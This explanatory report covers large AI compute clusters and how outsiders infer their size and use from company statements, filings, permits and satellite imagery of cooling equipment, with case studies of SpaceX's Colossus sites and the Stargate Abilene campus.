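# Large AI compute clusters and what they show about the purpose of training runs

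## Clusters, training runs and what an observer can ask

An AI compute cluster is a large set of specialised processors connected by a network fast enough for them to work together on one job. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic use clusters to train AI models and to run the finished models for customers. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps public databases of AI hardware, lists single sites that can draw over 1,000 megawatts, enough to power a city the size of San Diego. Developers publish little about how many processors they use, how large their training runs are or what a given data centre is for, so outsiders try to infer this from satellite photographs, building permits, chip sales and company accounts. The main difficulty is that hardware limits what a developer can do but does not determine what the developer does within that limit.

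### From one chip to a fleet

The basic unit of a cluster is the accelerator, a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. A server combines several accelerators with ordinary processors, memory and network cards, and operators stack servers in racks a little over two metres tall. In recent designs the rack works almost as one server. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack, for example, holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, and its internal links carry 130 terabytes per second.

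*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Meta, describes the layout of a 150-megawatt system with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Each rack holds 36 GPUs, and cables connect the racks in pairs. The system occupies five buildings, each with four halls. A "back-end" network gives each GPU 800 gigabits per second for exchanging data with other GPUs, and a slower "front-end" network carries general traffic. The system is part of a planned one-gigawatt cluster.

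Delays inside such a network grow with distance. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) compares delays in Meta's network with the delay between two GPUs in the same rack. The delay was 7 times as long between racks in the same zone of a building, 15 times as long between zones, and 30 times as long between buildings. Meta still runs more than 100,000 GPUs across neighbouring buildings as one cluster, but its software has to work around those delays.

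A campus is a group of data centre buildings on one site, and it may hold one or more clusters. Public databases often don't distinguish between campuses and clusters. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation*, for instance, applies the word "cluster" to accelerators on one continuous campus and treats fast networking as optional. In the stricter engineering sense, a cluster is a group of chips joined by a fast network, so two adjacent halls of chips with no fast link between them are two clusters.

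The next level above the campus is the fleet, which is every accelerator a developer can use, owned or rented, at every site. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips, under agreements that include up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and another 5 from Google and Broadcom. An observer could learn little about a fleet like that from any single building.

### Why the chips must keep exchanging data

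A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. Reflection's model Beam has 501.3 billion of them, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). At two bytes each, they take up about a terabyte, while one GB300 GPU has less than 300 gigabytes of memory. The model must therefore be split across several chips, which constantly pass intermediate results to one another.

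The other reason is speed. To finish training in weeks, a developer makes many copies of the model and gives each copy different data. Each group of chips computes how the parameters should change to improve its copy's predictions, and the groups then combine these changes so that every copy starts the next step with the same parameters. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) states that, as a result, every accelerator must finish its share of a step before any can start the next. The slowest chip therefore sets the pace. Ardestani and colleagues found that cutting the power of even one GPU can slow a whole job.

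This rhythm shows up in the electricity supply. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a 50,000-GPU training job might draw 35 megawatts while its chips compute and 7 while they communicate, swinging between the two every few seconds. An ordinary cloud data centre runs millions of small, unrelated jobs, so its total load changes gradually over minutes or hours.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and inference

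That lockstep picture fits pretraining best. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data. Beam's pretraining used 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). This stage also needs the most accelerators on a single job, so Meta's engineers planned their power supply around it.

Reinforcement-learning post-training comes later and works differently. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides each step into three stages. The model attempts tasks, the system scores the attempts, and a training stage adjusts the parameters based on the scores. Generating the attempts takes 50% to 80% of the time and is the same operation as answering a customer, so a training run can spend most of its hours on inference.

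Developers arrange this mixture in more than one way. *ReFlow* (2026) describes recent systems that generate attempts on one set of machines while another set updates the model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) instead describes alternating the two activities on the same chips. In one large run, Reflection used 10,500 GB300 GPUs for four weeks and produced over 100 million attempts. Where the generating machines are separate, they mainly need periodic copies of the updated model, so this kind of training probably puts less load on the network between them than pretraining does.

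Experiments are the trial runs that precede the final training run, the one that produces a released model. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), companies use many times as much computing for experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as for final runs. A busy training site may never host a final run.

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. One request does not depend on the next, so the chips in a data center can serve customers without all working in sync. The data center can also be far from its customers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel between a model in Texas and a user in New York, while a 1,000-word answer takes about 10 seconds to generate.

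### The units

The most common confusion is between FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations that measures the size of a training run, and FLOP/s, the rate at which a machine performs them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Arithmetic operations; the size of a run | A recent frontier training run takes about 10^26 FLOP |
| FLOP/s | Operations per second; the speed of a machine | 25,000 A100 chips × 3 × 10^14 = 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, probably the cluster that trained GPT-4 |
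| H100-equivalent (H100e) | Capacity as a number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak 8-bit speed | One GB300 GPU: 5 × 10^15 ÷ 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 2.5 H100e |
| IT power | Peak draw of the computing equipment alone | 100,000 chips × 1 kW × 1.53 × 1.14 ≈ 174 MW |
| PUE | Total facility power ÷ IT power | 244 MW ÷ 174 MW ≈ 1.4 |
| Utilisation | Share of peak speed that a job achieves | 368 ÷ 1,979 trillion FLOP/s ≈ 19% |

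Nvidia lists its GB300 rack at 720 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, or 10^16 per GPU. But Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that Nvidia normally quotes speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that doubles the figure and that most training does not use. The table therefore uses half of Nvidia's figure, 5 × 10^15 per GPU.

The power factors come from Epoch AI, which estimates that a server draws 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs, all the IT equipment draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the whole facility draws 1.4 times as much as the IT equipment. That last factor is a peak PUE, the ratio at full load. Companies usually publish an annual average PUE, which tends to be lower (Google's was 1.09 in 2025).

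The utilisation figure comes from *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on Nvidia's own training software. So even a tuned system can leave four-fifths of its advertised 8-bit speed unused.

### Size, possible run and use

How large a cluster is, how large a training run it could support and what it is for are separate questions. People often confuse them, and SpaceX's Colossus 1 in Memphis shows why that is a mistake.

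Its size is fairly clear. Anthropic put it in May 2026 at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs.

The largest training run a cluster could carry is harder to estimate, because it depends on the number of chips, their speed, their utilisation, the length of the run and whether the chips can work as one machine. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced Grok models on Colossus 1 together with two campuses more than ten miles away. Delays on the links between sites hindered this, as did the mix of chip generations at Colossus 1, since newer chips wait for older ones when they run in lockstep. The three campuses did not work as one machine, so an outsider who added up their chips would have overestimated the largest possible run.

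Colossus 1's use then changed while its hardware stayed in place. The cluster had trained Grok 4, but SpaceX now leased all of it to Anthropic, a competitor, which announced that the capacity would go to subscribers of its Claude products. Elon Musk explained the lease by saying that training had already moved to the newer Colossus 2, as reported in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. His explanation is compatible with Bloomberg's account but more flattering. Musk has also described the deal as a 180-day lease that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so the use may change again.

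Even when a tenant states plainly how it uses a cluster, the cluster may still support training indirectly. Each request that Anthropic serves from Memphis frees capacity elsewhere in its fleet, possibly for training. Many sites come with no statement, and Epoch AI concedes that even after a perfect analysis of a data centre, it would sometimes not know who uses it.

### What "purpose" can mean

The question of use needs splitting further, because people mean at least three things by the purpose of a cluster.

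A large cluster may be used for training or inference, and its hardware is only a loose guide to which. Meta's engineers write that their cluster can do either. A site with enough power and networking for pretraining can generally handle inference too, but it is less safe to assume that a site suited to inference can handle pretraining.

An observer who asks about a training run's purpose may be asking what kind of model is being trained. Most attention goes to general-purpose language models, but companies also train recommender systems, which choose the videos and adverts a person sees, and models for driving and for scientific work such as weather forecasting. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, note that the large supercomputers of 2017 and 2018 served mainly scientific research.

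The amount of computation a chip count implies also depends on the kind of model. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) reports a test in which each GPU processed 8,192 samples, at 58.67 million operations per sample, in 107.5 milliseconds. That is about 4.5 trillion FLOP/s, or 1.43% of the chip's peak of 312 trillion. The test was small, with six GPUs, but low utilisation is common for recommenders of this type. The same chips could represent a much smaller run, in FLOP, at a company that trains mostly recommenders.

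Or they may mean what the developer hopes to achieve, such as selling subscriptions, automating its own research or renting out capacity. Ardestani and colleagues open their paper by calling electricity the main bottleneck in "the race toward Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Their measurements of racks and switchboards would not have revealed that ambition. Two companies could train near-identical models on identical clusters for very different purposes, so evidence about aims must come mostly from what people say and how they spend money.

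### Who asks

Forecasters mostly want to know how large a training run can be. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the computing used to train notable models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, and many forecasts of AI progress rely on that trend. In its explainer, Epoch AI takes the roughly 100,000 H100e that trained Grok 4 and multiplies by five for each of two years, which gives 2.5 million H100e for the largest run at the end of that period. Satellite photographs can help to check whether anyone is building a cluster of that size.

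Investors care more about how clusters are used. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting out compute, a different business from the one Colossus 1 was built for. The sums are also large. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected on its *AI data centers* page that capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

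Governments have several reasons to ask about AI clusters. Pilz and colleagues mention national competitiveness, planning for the electrical grid, and the possibility of regulating AI through its hardware. To enforce a rule that applied only to large training runs, a regulator would need to know about the runs themselves, not just the number of chips. Grid operators need to know whether a site does training or inference because their power swings differ. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding by the Texas grid operator that a sudden loss of 2.0 to 2.6 gigawatts of data centre load could destabilise the whole state's grid.

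### Weighing a clue

An observer can rarely prove what a training run is for, so they need a way to measure how strongly a piece of evidence favors one explanation over another. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. The observer multiplies their prior odds by this ratio to get their updated odds.

Suppose an analyst thinks a new site is equally likely to be for large training runs or for inference, so the odds of training are 1 to 1. The analyst then learns that a very fast network joins all the site's buildings. If 60% of training sites and 15% of inference sites have such a network (both figures are invented), it is 60 ÷ 15 = 4 times as common at training sites. The odds of training become 4 to 1, or an 80% probability. A colleague who started with odds of 1 to 4 would now be at even odds.

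A remote location, by contrast, has a ratio close to 1, because distance from users hardly matters for most inference. It should therefore move the estimate very little, even if it fits a story about a secret training site very well. Ratios can be multiplied only when the clues are independent, so a press release and ten news articles that repeat it count as one clue.

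## Reading a company's own figures

Most outside estimates of a cluster start from a number someone at the company has given, such as "550,000 GPUs" or "1 gigawatt". Such a number can be true and still mislead by a factor of two, because the same words can describe several quantities. For example, in autumn 2026 Elon Musk's chip counts for SpaceX's Colossus 2, a group of data centres in and around Memphis, implied about 3 million H100e by the end of the year. Epoch AI's estimate in late November was 1.475 million.

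### What to ask of an announced number

The name "GB200" is often confusing. Nvidia uses it for a "superchip", a package of two GPUs and one CPU. A GB200 NVL72 rack holds 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. In Epoch AI's experience, people in the industry who say 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 individual GPUs.

Readers can use a cluster's power to check whether a company is counting GPUs or superchips, which contain two GPUs each. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, describes the first cluster at Colossus 2 as about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per processor. One GPU of this generation draws at least 1 kilowatt, so with Epoch AI's factor of 1.53 for the rest of the server, a superchip would need more than 3 kilowatts. SpaceX is therefore counting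 GPUs, and a reader who took them for superchips would think the cluster had twice as many GPUs as it does.

A company can also announce chips when they are ordered, delivered, installed or powered. SpaceX reports "Nameplate Compute Draw", which is the number of installed GPUs multiplied by the power each one needs. SpaceX says that this is neither actual consumption nor utilisation, and that it excludes cooling. The measure stood at 1.0 gigawatt on 31 March 2026, but the clusters that SpaceX describes as already online come to only about 750 megawatts: 430 at Colossus 2 and, using the filing's figure for power per chip, roughly 320 at the older Colossus 1. Rounding may account for a little of the difference. The most likely explanation for the rest is that SpaceX counted part of its next batch of chips, which were installed but not yet running.

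Power figures are as ambiguous as chip counts. For Colossus 2 at the end of October, Epoch AI's estimates imply about 1,090 megawatts for the servers, 1,246 for all the IT equipment and 1,680 for the whole facility with its cooling. Any of these is a fair measure of the cluster's size. SpaceX's phrase "compute power" seems to mean the smallest, while a utility or a turbine supplier will normally mean the largest. Average consumption is different again, and Epoch AI finds that it is typically 60% to 80% of capacity.

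It also helps to ask which sites a figure covers and whether one network connects them. SpaceX defines "Colossus II" as its data centres in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi, and calls them part of a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". That gigawatt includes Colossus 1, which Bloomberg reported did not work well as one machine with neighbouring sites. Epoch AI counts together buildings that share an owner or operator and are usually less than 10 kilometres apart, and it does not require fast links between them.

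Ownership matters mainly when someone adds up figures from several companies. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe develops the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. All three have good reason to announce the same capacity, so adding their figures together could count it three times.

The last thing to settle is the date a figure refers to. Journalists often confuse what a company is running with what it plans, even when the original statement kept them apart. *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that Colossus 2 will gain 660,000 GPUs by the end of 2026 for a total of "more than 500,000", which is smaller than the planned addition alone. The article has evidently paired the planned additions with the number already running, which it gives correctly further down.

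### Colossus 2 in autumn 2026

The numbers in that article come from a post by Musk on 25 September. *马斯克放话：Colossus 2部署的英伟达芯片年底或增加一倍*, by 卜 for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives a fuller account. Musk said that Colossus 2 had 550,000 chips, made up of 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s. Another 220,000 GB300s would start running the following week and 220,000 more in November. If all went well, a final 220,000 would follow by the end of December, bringing the total to 1.21 million.

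Some headlines gave a larger number. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, gave a total of nearly 1.44 million, which is right only for both sites together. The difference is the 230,000 chips at Colossus 1, which Musk listed as 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s.

The chips at Colossus 1 are also much weaker on average. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site at 276,000 H100e, or 1.2 per chip, compared with about 2.53 per chip at Colossus 2. This total confirms the reading of "GB200" above, because Musk's chip counts add up to 276,000 H100e only if each GB200 is a single GPU.

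The conversion to power also requires a figure for power per chip. SpaceX's second cluster at Colossus 2 has 110,000 GB300s and 220 megawatts of compute power, or 2.0 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's factor of 1.14 for networking and other equipment raises this to 2.28 kilowatts of IT power. With the same factor, the next phase in the filing, at least 220,000 chips and over 400 megawatts, comes to about 2.07 kilowatts per chip. A middle value of 2.2 gives the following.

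| Colossus 2 | Chips | H100e | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running on 25 September, according to Musk | 550,000 | 1.39 million | 1,210 MW |
| With the batch due around the start of October | 770,000 | 1.95 million | 1,690 MW |
| With the November batch | 990,000 | 2.50 million | 2,180 MW |
| With the December batch | 1,210,000 | 3.06 million | 2,660 MW |
| Epoch AI's late-November estimate | about 584,000 (implied) | 1.475 million | 1,246 MW |

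Epoch AI's estimate is within about 6% of the number that Musk gave for September, so the apparent conflict is almost entirely about the additions, and most of it is due to timing. According to *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI* (Winer, 2026), Epoch AI's figure was still the current one in early December but is based on imagery from 28 October. The difference between 1.21 million chips and 584,000 is 626,000, and Musk had scheduled 440,000 of those (70%) for November and December, after the imagery was taken.

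That leaves about 186,000 chips, which is most of the batch due around the start of October. They may have been late, but the difference is also within the method's margin of error. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and 1,690 megawatts is 1.36 times 1,246. These figures alone are therefore not enough to determine whether Musk missed the first date.

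The remaining difference may arise because Epoch AI and Musk count different buildings. Epoch AI counted three buildings in operation in October. Baxtel's *xAI*, a page in a directory of data centres, reports that SpaceX is adding two campuses in Southaven, with 420,000 more GPUs, to the Colossus 2 complex. If some of Musk's 660,000 chips were for those campuses, a count based on the three buildings would miss them. Epoch AI projects 1,776 megawatts for the site it tracks in early 2027, enough for about 807,000 chips. Adding the 420,000 GPUs for Southaven gives 1.23 million, which is very close to Musk's total. This may be a coincidence, though, as Musk does not specify in his timetable which buildings the new chips would occupy.

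Outside estimates also lag. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, second to Amazon's New Carlisle campus. By the end of the month Colossus 2 ranked first, based on a picture taken before that update.

SpaceX's accounts suggest that the 946 figure was out of date well before then. The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* cites a company-wide capacity of 1.4 gigawatts from SpaceX's second-quarter report. At the filing's power per chip, Musk's 550,000 chips at Colossus 2 need about 1,090 megawatts and Colossus 1 needs about 320, for a total of about 1.41 gigawatts. This is good evidence for Musk's September count but weaker evidence that all 550,000 chips were running by the summer, because SpaceX's measure counts installed chips.

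Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Musk's posts and the share-sale filing among its sources, and its early figures for the site are SpaceX's megawatts multiplied by 1.14. Agreement between Epoch AI and SpaceX is therefore only partly independent confirmation. The cooling equipment visible from above provides more independent evidence. In June, it suggested about 850 megawatts of IT power, compared with the 946 derived from the filing.

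### Could the site power 1.2 million chips?

A company's chip count implies how much electricity the chips need, which can be checked against records kept by others. At the site's present ratio of facility power to IT power (1,680 ÷ 1,246, or about 1.35), the full 1.21 million chips would need about 3,600 megawatts.

The documented supply is far smaller. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts generation on or near the site at about 1,300 megawatts, with more under construction. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility for the region, agreed in August to provide "more than 100 MW" to two of the buildings. The total of about 1,400 megawatts is below the 1,680 that Epoch AI estimates for October, so Cleanview's count was probably out of date by then.

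On 29 November Musk posted that a new high-voltage link to the TVA would bring almost 1 gigawatt more. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) finds that the TVA had not publicly specified a capacity, a date or a line. SpaceX is also building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant, according to Morales. If the plant is additional to the turbines Cleanview counted, and the link delivers all that Musk described, the supply reaches 3,600 megawatts, which is just enough. If the plant and the turbines overlap, it is nearer 2,400. Batteries and running below peak would stretch the supply somewhat, but the December batch still seems to depend on nearly everything arriving on time.

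Musk's next statement did not clear this up. On 6 December he quoted the 1,246-megawatt estimate and wrote that the site would be "~double that number within ~30 days", or about 2,500 megawatts. If the October and November batches were already running, the site was at about 2,180 megawatts and close to that figure. If 1,246 megawatts was still correct, SpaceX would have to start up some 570,000 chips in a month, after taking 64 days to bring 110,000 GB300s online in the second cluster. Crews can prepare several batches at once, so the comparison is not quite fair, but in that case the promise would still be very hard to believe.

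A sensible estimate for early December is therefore 550,000 to 990,000 running chips, or 1.4 to 2.5 million H100e, while the 3 million figure refers to planned capacity. The October imagery and the state of the power supply suggest that the lower half of the estimated range is more likely.

### Posts, press releases and filings

A company's figures deserve the most weight when they appear in a registration statement, at least if they describe the present. Under US law, investors can recover losses from a company over a material error in a registration statement without proving that the company meant to mislead them, while someone who sues over a social media post generally has to show intent or recklessness. Investors have much less protection for statements about plans. SpaceX's claim that it "brought online" a cluster in 91 days can be checked, but its filing introduces the next phase of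 220,000 chips with "we expect" and opens with a warning about statements of that kind.

A press release is usually somewhere in between. Lawyers and partners have often read it, but the company chooses which unit to use and when to publish. Many press releases give a minimum, such as Anthropic's figure of more than 300 megawatts for Colossus 1. Epoch AI's estimate of 340 megawatts is consistent with that figure, but a site twice as large would be too, so the figure is reliable as a lower limit but not as an estimate of the site's actual size.

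Posts are the least formal of these sources and sometimes the most informative. Musk's September post gave chip types and monthly batches, which no SpaceX filing did, and its count of chips already in place largely agreed with the quarterly report. The post is weaker evidence about future dates. Suppose Musk would announce a December target nine times in ten if the chips were going to be on time, and seven times in ten if they were going to be late (both numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio is then 9 ÷ 7, or about 1.3, so the post should hardly change anyone's opinion about whether the December target will be met.

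Musk was more careful with investors. On SpaceX's August earnings call, management said it expected more than 2 gigawatts of installed compute by the end of the year (Bavto, 2026). Reaching 2 gigawatts from 1.4 would take about 300,000 more GB300s, fewer than half of the 660,000 in the September post. Plans may have grown between the call and the post, but a chief executive also has reason to give investors a number that is easy to beat, because he has to explain a miss on the next call.

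What the speaker gains from a figure also matters. SpaceX rents out computing power, so a high figure reassures customers that capacity will be available, and it probably helps with lenders and recruits. A developer asking a utility for a connection may exaggerate to reserve more power than it needs. The same developer has reason to give neighbours or an air-quality regulator a lower figure. The TVA gains nothing from a large number it might fail to deliver, which is one reason to treat its "more than 100 MW" as a firm commitment and Musk's gigawatt as a hope until the utility confirms it.

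A company can also benefit from keeping a figure vague. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft of the registration statement put the cost of the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt. In the version filed in June, SpaceX said only that construction costs were "considerably lower than industry benchmarks". SpaceX's reasons for the change are unknown, but a precise cost would help customers negotiate a lower rent. Morningstar compares the deleted figure with Anthropic's payments of $1.25 billion a month and concludes that SpaceX could recover its spending in under a month. But at $2.7 million per megawatt, 430 megawatts cost about $1.2 billion, which can hardly include the chips. Epoch AI's estimate for the same two clusters, chips included, is $18.6 billion, or about fifteen months of those payments, not counting running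 costs.

Analysts have interests too. In November, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) wrote in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that SpaceX had raised its plan for 2027 to about 13 gigawatts. They said they had identified sites for more than 9 gigawatts and that 3.6 were under construction. They sell a database of such sites and had earlier defended a 10-gigawatt plan that others thought impossible, so they have reason to want the 13-gigawatt plan to succeed. But they give all three figures, which lets readers see that work has begun on only 3.6 gigawatts.

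Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve extra weight. When an analyst on the August call pressed Musk about a target of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027, Musk called it tentative and said that delays would probably reduce the total to about 15. SpaceX deliberately builds power and cooling ahead of its chips, so even 15 gigawatts would overstate the computing capacity in place by then.

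## Measuring a site from satellites, permits and cooling equipment

When a company publishes no figures, or figures that need checking, an outsider can measure its buildings. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the number and size of a data centre's cooling fans give a rough idea of how much power its chips can draw. At a large AI data centre, the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or along the walls, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI publishes its procedure for making estimates from these photographs, along with some of the mistakes it has made.

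### Finding and recognising a site

Searches usually start from a tip, such as a news story that names a county. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers looked over images of the county until they found a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. The researchers also find sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in an Ohio business park.

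From above, data halls and many warehouses are large buildings with flat, pale roofs, but analysts can tell them apart by the equipment around them. Cooling units are boxes with fans on top, while backup generators are narrower boxes without fans, in regular rows beside the building. The substation, which connects the site to the grid, usually looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables. If an analyst sees only lorries and loading bays around the edges, the building is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Substations in China and the United Arab Emirates are often indoors, so an analyst who looked only for grey slabs would miss sites there.

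Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 show land clearing and new roofs, but each pixel is ten metres across. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires a resolution of about 30 centimetres. Recent images at that resolution can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each, which limits how often anyone outside a government can check a site.

### Dating the construction

A campus comes into use one building at a time, so an estimate of its size needs a date. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* shows that dating a building can require comparing several sources. On 26 September 2025, an image of the eight-building site in Texas showed parked cars beside Building 1, but lorries and construction equipment beside Building 2. Four days later Crusoe, the developer, announced that the first phase, which includes both buildings, was "live". Epoch AI counted only Building 1 as in use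 at that point. It dated Building 2 to 24 December, the completion date in a state construction filing, and an image from January was consistent with that.

In a satellite image from 24 March 2026, buildings 3 and 4 at the Abilene site looked finished, though few cars were parked near them. A month later Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational there, enough for only two buildings, so Epoch AI dated the start of buildings 3 and 4 to 23 May. Someone using only the March image would have doubled their estimate of the site's operational capacity two months too early.

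The dates for the last two buildings are less certain. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI assumed that Building 3 started seven months after that September, so it estimated that Building 8 would start seven months after March, in early November. But Epoch AI's own timeline has Building 3 starting on 23 May, eight months after September, which would move Building 8's start to late November. The site's headline figure of 824 megawatts of IT power includes the last two buildings. The last figure with direct support is 618 megawatts for six buildings, which Oracle gave on its earnings call of 10 September.

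Images are better evidence that a building is unfinished than that it is working. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a planned 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April showed that workers had not finished the foundations, and the visible steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase, but by April it had also pushed back the promised opening from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for the first phase.

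### What permits add

Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre with backup generators normally needs an air-quality permit. The application usually gives the number of generators and the power of each. In one notice, the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment proposed to let a data centre add 44 emergency engines and 16 cooling towers. Assuming each engine supplies 3 megawatts, the 44 would supply 132 megawatts.

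If an operator backs up the whole site, the generators' total capacity will at least equal the site's peak power. But Epoch AI finds that some sites have far less backup than they would need to run at full power, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centres. Adding up the generators at one of those sites would underestimate its peak power.

Applications can also contain blueprints, addresses and the number of buildings planned, but they don't always include a familiar company name. The Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's notice *Westwood Solutions LLC*, for a site in Omaha, describes the applicant only as a data processing centre. According to 3 News Now's *Google seeks to stretch farther in northwest Omaha*, city documents show Westwood asking for more land on Google's behalf.

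A permit describes what a company is allowed to build, but the company might build less, more or something different. The Federation of American Scientists reports that by April 2025 photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, when the operator had permission for 15. After complaints the operator began removing some, and an image from October showed 12. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, an image from May 2026 showed workers levelling the ground for nine more buildings in place of an earlier design.

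### From fans to megawatts

To convert cooling equipment into power, Epoch AI fitted statistical models to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. One model predicts the capacity of an air-cooled chiller from its number of fans. Another does the same for cooling towers, which get rid of heat by evaporating water. The analyst then applies two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

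Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the cooling equipment also removes from lights and power supplies. It lies between 1 and the peak PUE. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 at companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 elsewhere, unless it has better evidence for a particular site.

Google's site in Omaha was a good test of the first step. Seven cooling towers stand beside one building there, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model's estimate of their total capacity was 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed their water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "ton" of cooling, or 4,396 watts of heat, so the permitted flow implies a capacity of 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts, or 211.7 megawatts. The two figures differ by less than 1%.

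This match is less reassuring for estimates of IT power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts should mean between 175 and 210 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates only 79 megawatts per building. By that estimate, an analyst who measured the towers perfectly and applied the formula would still have arrived at more than twice the actual IT power. Google may have installed spare towers, or sized them for very hot days or for future chips.

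Across its other checks, Epoch AI finds that the cooling model's predictions fall between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate from a known number of chips. But it adjusted the model using the same reference data, so errors at new sites may be larger. Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, because how much heat a machine removes depends on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so about 20 of the 99 sites in its database are probably off by more than that.

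For Colossus 1, the model gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts. In its report, the Federation of American Scientists notes that this range includes the published figure of 300 megawatts, but the range is so wide that the match is only weak evidence of the model's accuracy. The report's author had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the report is not a fully independent check on the method.

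The worst known failure came from misidentifying the equipment. At Fairwater in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts mistook the machines outside one building for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers, which blow air over closed pipes. This removes much less heat per fan than evaporating water does, so the model greatly overestimated each machine's cooling capacity.

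Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building at 369 megawatts of IT power, about a quarter of the mistaken figure, and does not list the cooling model among its methods for the site. The analysts had noticed the mistake because 1.5 gigawatts was absurd for a building of that size. If the same confusion had produced an answer only 50% too high at another site, it might well have gone unnoticed. The factor of 1.4 describes how the method normally performs, so it offers little protection against misidentifying a machine, which can cause a much larger error.

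### Six estimates of one building

The best protection against such mistakes is to have several sources that could not all be wrong for the same reason. For Abilene, Epoch AI gathered six estimates of each building's total power, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch chose 147 as the most trustworthy. An analyst with only one of the six could have been as much as 29% above that figure or 5% below it.

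The 147 megawatts include cooling. The computing equipment accounts for 103, which makes the peak PUE about 1.43. Eight buildings at 147 megawatts each come to 1,176 megawatts, close to the 1.2 gigawatts Epoch AI projects for the finished site.

Oracle's September figure of 618 megawatts for six buildings is exactly six times the 103 megawatts per building that Crusoe had already reported. Oracle probably multiplied the same design figure, so its total is little evidence of whether the equipment inside really draws 103 megawatts per building at its peak. It does show that the design had not changed and that six buildings were ready.

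### From megawatts to chips

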